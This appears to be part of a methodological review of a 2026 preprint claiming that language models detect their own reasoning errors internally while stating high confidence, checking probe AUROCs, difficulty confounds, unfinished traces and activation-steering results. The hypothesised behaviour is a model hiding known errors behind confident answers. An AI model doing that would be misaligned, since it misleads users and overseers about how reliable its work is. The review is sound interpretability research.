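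Whether an unused signal could be a belief depends on the theory of belief. Smolin and Wilder describe an interpretationist view, on which a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing that belief to it. On this view, a model that builds on a wrong step without any sign of doubt doesn't believe that the step is wrong, whatever a probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation, but they also require that the model use it, so a signal that has no effect on anything the model does isn't a belief on their account either. The two theories can give different answers when a model consistently behaves as if it doubted a step but has no single internal representation of the doubt.

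An experiment could distinguish doubt about a particular step from a general loss of confidence. The experimenter plants an error in one step of a trace and asks the model, in separate runs, to continue, find the faulty step, bet on the result, or reuse the number elsewhere. If the model believes the step is wrong, that belief should affect its behavior in all four runs, and repairing the step should remove the effect. The experimenter then raises the probe's error signal at a sound step. If the model uses the signal as a belief, it should distrust that step and the results that depend on it, but still trust the others. If it becomes hesitant about the whole problem, the signal is more like a general loss of confidence.

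## One published result taken through the checks

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Yuan and colleagues, is a good case for a full assessment because it covers every stage from fitting a probe to altering activations. It concludes that language models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in the result, and that this internal error signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

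The preprint is dated 12 May 2026, and no revised version appears to have followed by early October. Subhnil and colleagues cite it as a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, describes that workshop as non-archival and open to work at any stage, so a fuller version may still appear elsewhere.

### Design and main results

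Yuan and colleagues had nine models attempt 100 problems from MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark. Each model wrote one trace per problem, always picking the most probable token. The researchers prompted the models to number their steps and finish with a line beginning "ANSWER:", and labelled each trace by its final answer. They standardised the activations at each trace's last token, fitted a logistic regression probe at each candidate layer, and kept the layer with the best five-fold cross-validated AUROC. For five models, they also report the AUROC on 200 other problems.

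| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | not reported |
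| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

Each problem has only one trace, so no problem can fall on both sides of a cross-validation split, and the 200 new problems were not used to choose the layer. The lowest score on the new problems, 0.724, is about five standard errors above chance, so the final outcome is decodable in all five models. The 0.95 in the abstract comes from Qwen2.5-3B, which scored highest; the median is 0.811.

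The other four models have only cross-validated scores, taken at the layer that maximised them. Choosing the layer this way did not visibly inflate the score for Qwen2.5-3B, which was just as high on new problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC dropped by 0.19, or about four standard errors. Sampling error and the choice of layer are probably not enough to explain that drop. The two sets of problems may differ in composition or in how the researchers processed them. The 72B probe's score of 0.977 is provisional until someone tests the probe on new problems.

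### Two scores for one probe

In a separate comparison of positions within the trace, the Qwen2.5-3B probe has an AUROC of 0.800 at the last token, based on 89 examples. That is about three standard errors below 0.956, and the paper gives no explanation for the lower score or for how the 89 examples were chosen. The claim that the first reasoning step captures 98% of full-trace performance is based on comparing that step's AUROC of 0.787 with 0.800. Compared with 0.956, the first step captures 82%, or 63% if we count only the part of each AUROC above 0.5.

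Unfinished traces may contribute to the high scores. The settings list a limit of 512 new tokens for reasoning and 1,024 for a condition called "full". Qwen2.5-72B solved fewer problems than Qwen2.5-1.5B, although it has 48 times as many parameters. This may be because many of its traces reached the limit, or because the software failed to find the answers in them. A probe at the last token could easily recognise an unfinished trace, because it ends in the middle of the working instead of just after an answer.

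Yuan and colleagues interpret the 72B model's high score as a sign that larger models represent errors more linearly. But AUROC would also be high, and accuracy low, if many traces were unfinished. This would explain the Qwen2.5-3B result less completely. If the probe recognised every unfinished trace and had an AUROC of 0.80 on the rest, 78% of the wrong traces would have to be unfinished to give an overall AUROC of 0.956. The paper doesn't report this share.

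The probe also needed little training data. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached a cross-validated AUROC of 0.917 with ten problems and 0.956 with twenty, about the same as with a hundred. Either a strong error signal or a simple property with a large effect on the activations, such as whether the trace has ended, would produce this result.

### What the text already shows

Yuan and colleagues write that the signal is present from the first step, before any error appears in the text. But they labelled only final answers, so they don't know where the first error occurs in each trace. In one of their examples, a farmer has 52 cows, each of which gives 5 litres of milk a day, and the problem asks for the weekly total. The model correctly computes 52 × 5 = 260 in step 1, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7 in step 2. A high score after step 1 could only forecast failure, because the trace contains no error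 yet.

At the end of this trace, the probe gives an error score of 0.932, while the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can find the mistake by reading the trace, although according to the paper no surface cue distinguishes it from a correct one.

The text baseline is a logistic regression on weighted word counts from the first step. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-3B is 0.590, compared with 0.787 for the probe, and the paper calls the 0.197 difference a "concealment gap". The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, but the paper gives no interval for the text baseline. If both scores come from 89 examples and their errors are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.35. The probe probably beats word counts, but by an uncertain amount. The sample size is also unclear, because the same 0.787 appears with 89 examples in one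 table and 200 in another.

The probe also has more information than the text classifier, because its activation reflects both the problem and the step, while the text classifier apparently received only the step. Some of the "concealed" information may therefore be stated in the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the activations' gain over token probabilities fell from 0.153 to about 0.05 once the baseline included facts about the question. When both classifiers included the question's difficulty, activations improved on word counts by only 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

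The paper has no text classifier for the full trace, which produced the headline result. It reports no significant difference between right and wrong examples in length (p = 0.211) or density of numbers (p = 0.726), but these tests seem to concern the first step too. On finished traces from other Qwen models, Subhnil and colleagues' eleven text features scored within 0.04 of a much larger probe, so a full-trace text baseline could narrow the gap considerably.

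### The difficulty control

Yuan and colleagues did try to hold difficulty fixed, which most comparable studies have not done. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the problems with mixed outcomes. They report Cohen's d, the difference between the mean scores of wrong and right traces divided by the spread. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), which makes it easier to compare with the pooled results:

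| Model | Problems with mixed outcomes | d | AUROC implied by d | Pooled AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.737 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.811 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.852 |

In three models, wrong traces have clearly higher error scores than right traces on these problems. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the paper's text, which gives d as 0.55 to 0.83 with p below 0.05. The table includes a d of 0.13 and no value above 0.69. For the d of 0.13, p would be about 0.5 even if all 90 traces were independent.

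For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the difference has the wrong sign and is not significant (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of mixed problems, which is reasonable, but Qwen2.5-7B had one fewer mixed problem and they count its result as support. Problem difficulty could account for all of the R1 model's pooled 0.852. On Bulut's 128 MATH problems, the pass rate of a problem's other attempts predicted this model's outcomes with an AUROC of 0.981.

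The paper also doesn't specify how the means were computed. If all traces from the mixed problems were pooled, some of the difficulty confound remains. Suppose the model gets four of five attempts right on half of these problems and one of five on the other half, and the probe scores every attempt at the easier problems 0 and every attempt at the harder ones 1. The mean score is then 0.2 for right traces and 0.8 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group, so d is 1.5 even though the probe never distinguishes two attempts at the same problem. Averaging within each problem first would give a difference of zero between right and wrong traces.

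The paper's best-of-N experiment is a second test within problems, although Yuan and colleagues present it as an intervention. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score. These are the percentages of problems answered correctly:

| Model and attempts | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3 | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
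| Qwen2.5-3B, 8 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 12 | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 12 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

The three random figures for each model estimate its average success rate, which is about 58% for Qwen2.5-3B and 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with these averages, choosing attempts with the probe gains up to 5 points on the smaller model and about nothing on the larger one. The difficulty control suggests the gain should be larger. On a problem that a model solves half the time, a probe with d = 0.55 should pick a correct attempt out of twelve about 71% of the time. Only some problems are like this, and the paper gives neither sample sizes nor intervals here, so the two experiments may be compatible. Together they suggest that any information the probe gives about the attempt is modest.

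*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports a similar contrast for predictors that read the early part of an AI agent's run. Their pooled AUROCs are 0.732 to 0.752, but their AUROCs within a task are only 0.498 to 0.542.

One result suggests that the probe's score reflects more than a fixed estimate of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the probe's average scores for wrong and right traces grows from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 later. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is already 0.41 at the first step. The growth in the 7B model could mean that the probe detects evidence from the attempt as it unfolds, but difficulty might also become easier to detect at later steps.

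### Comparison with the model's outputs

For Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues compared the probe with several alternatives:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about the answer | 0.721 |
| Unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues | 0.718 |
| Probability of the whole trace | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

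This comparison is broad, and the probe scores much higher than the output scores. (Its 0.953 is the cross-validated score, but using the 0.956 from new problems would not change the result.) However, only the probe was trained on examples, and unfinished traces could favour it here too. The probability of the whole trace is also a weak baseline, because Orgad and colleagues found that scores from the answer tokens alone can work much better. Yuan and colleagues also did not test how much the probe adds to a single predictor that combines the output scores.

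The evidence for concealment rests on stated confidence. A trace counts as "unfaithful" if the model rates its confidence at 4 or 5 and the probe's error score exceeds 0.5, and 65% of wrong traces meet both conditions. But wrong traces have an average confidence of 4.55, so most of them must meet the first condition. If a model always answered "5", every error the probe detected would count as unfaithful. Stated confidence also ranks right traces above wrong ones better than chance, so the model does express some of its uncertainty, though it uses little of the scale.

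### Four attempts to use the signal

Choosing among attempts tests how well the probe ranks traces, not whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The self-correction experiment doesn't test whether the model uses it either. Asking the model to review every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points in both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking it to review only the wrong solutions, which is equivalent to perfect error detection, raised accuracy by only 1 point. The experiment therefore shows that these models are bad at revising their work on request, and that no probe could have raised accuracy much more.

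The other two experiments change activations. In the steering experiment, Yuan and colleagues scale the probe's weights to a vector ŵ of length 1 and compute

h′ = h − α(ŵ·h)ŵ,

so the component along ŵ becomes (1 − α)(ŵ·h). With α = 1 the component disappears, and with α = 2 it changes sign. An activation with a component of 3 ends up at −3, but one at −3 ends up at 3. Unless all the components have the same sign, a large α therefore pushes some activations towards "correct" and others towards "error". Adding the same vector to every activation would have been a clearer test.

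The published code raises a further doubt because it fits the weights on standardised activations and then applies them to raw ones, without dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. When some coordinates vary much more than others, the resulting direction can differ a good deal from the one the division would give. Yuan and colleagues describe the code as simplified, so the full version may include this step.

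With steering, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points in Qwen2.5-3B and between 0 and +4 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reports no sample size for this test. With 200 problems, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 3.5 points. Subhnil and colleagues did not compare the results with random directions or refit a probe to check whether the information was gone. They cautiously conclude that steering did not raise accuracy consistently.

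In the last experiment, activations from a correct trace replace those of a new attempt at the same problem, or blend with them. The accuracies fit samples of 23 problems for Qwen2.5-3B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, though the paper doesn't state the numbers. On that assumption, the numbers of correct answers were:

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B, of 23 | Qwen2.5-7B, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 |
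| Full replacement | 8 | 5 |
| Blend with 30% from the correct trace | 12 | 3 |
| Blend with 50% from the correct trace | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 15 | 7 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 14 | 7 |

The abstract's claim that patching destroys the output's coherence entirely fits the equal blend, but full replacement left Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged. An equal mixture of activations from two differently worded traces may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and Yuan and colleagues say that the patched states are incompatible with the surrounding computation. The loss of coherence therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the error signal.

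Subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47, a gain of two problems if the sample is 15 problems. With that sample, a sign test gives p = 0.5 even if no correct answer became wrong, so the increase, which seems to contradict the paper's conclusion, is not evidence for or against it.

### Verdict on the seven claims

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
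| 1. A hyperplane splits the examples | Supported, but uninformative | 100 training traces in so many dimensions can be split under any labels |
| 2. The property is decodable | Supported in five models | AUROC of 0.724 to 0.956 on new problems |
| 3. The probe reads correctness and not a confound such as format | Left open | unknown number of unfinished traces, no text baseline for the full trace |
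| 4. The reading concerns this attempt | Left open, with some support in three models | few mixed problems, no clear effect in two models, little gain in choosing among attempts |
| 5. The probe adds to the text and outputs | Left open, though it beats each output score alone | weak text baseline without the problem, no combined predictor |
| 6. The model uses what the probe reads | Left open | small or disruptive interventions without random controls |
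| 7. The reading is a belief | Some evidence against | poor transfer to another subject |

The last verdict rests on tests with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A belief-like representation should work across subjects, but probes trained on mathematics had AUROCs on ARC of only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B result is more informative because a probe trained on ARC reached 0.69 on new questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, even the ARC-trained probe scored only 0.54, so there was little signal for the mathematics probe to detect. A different direction might still transfer better.

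"Diagnostic" is therefore a fair description if it means the probe predicts failure. The experiments do not justify "not causal" or the statement that a model "knows it is wrong but does not say so".

### Runs that would settle more

Several of the open questions need only modest additional work:

1. Raise the token limit, report how many traces still end without an answer, and recompute every AUROC on finished traces. If the 72B model's accuracy rises sharply and its AUROC falls, unfinished traces explain much of the original result.

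2. Probe the last token of the prompt. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes at this position and argue that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. If a correctness probe there already reached 0.787, the first step would have added nothing.

3. Measure the within-problem AUROC directly. With 18 mixed problems and five attempts at each, its 95% margin of error is about 0.13. With 100 problems and twenty attempts at each, split evenly between right and wrong, it would be about 0.03. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, offers most of the design, including a comparison with token entropy and log probability, although it takes the best layer from the same scores it reports. If Yuan and colleagues kept the traces from their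 best-of-12 experiment, they could run a first version without generating anything.

4. Build one predictor from the problem, the full text and all the output scores, then add the probe's score and report the gain.

5. Edit single errors. In the milk example, changing 30 to 7 and 7,800 to 1,820 gives a correct trace of almost the same length and wording. A probe that reads the error should give it a much lower score, while one that reads the problem's difficulty should hardly change. Repeating this on a few hundred traces would also show whether the probe responds at the faulty step or only at the end.

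6. Repeat the steering with a fixed push along the correctly rescaled direction, random directions of equal length, and at least several hundred problems.

Tests of belief can wait until the third and fifth of these results are in. If the probe can't distinguish a sound attempt from a failed one at the same problem, or its output doesn't change when someone corrects the error, then it isn't measuring anything about the step that could count as a belief.
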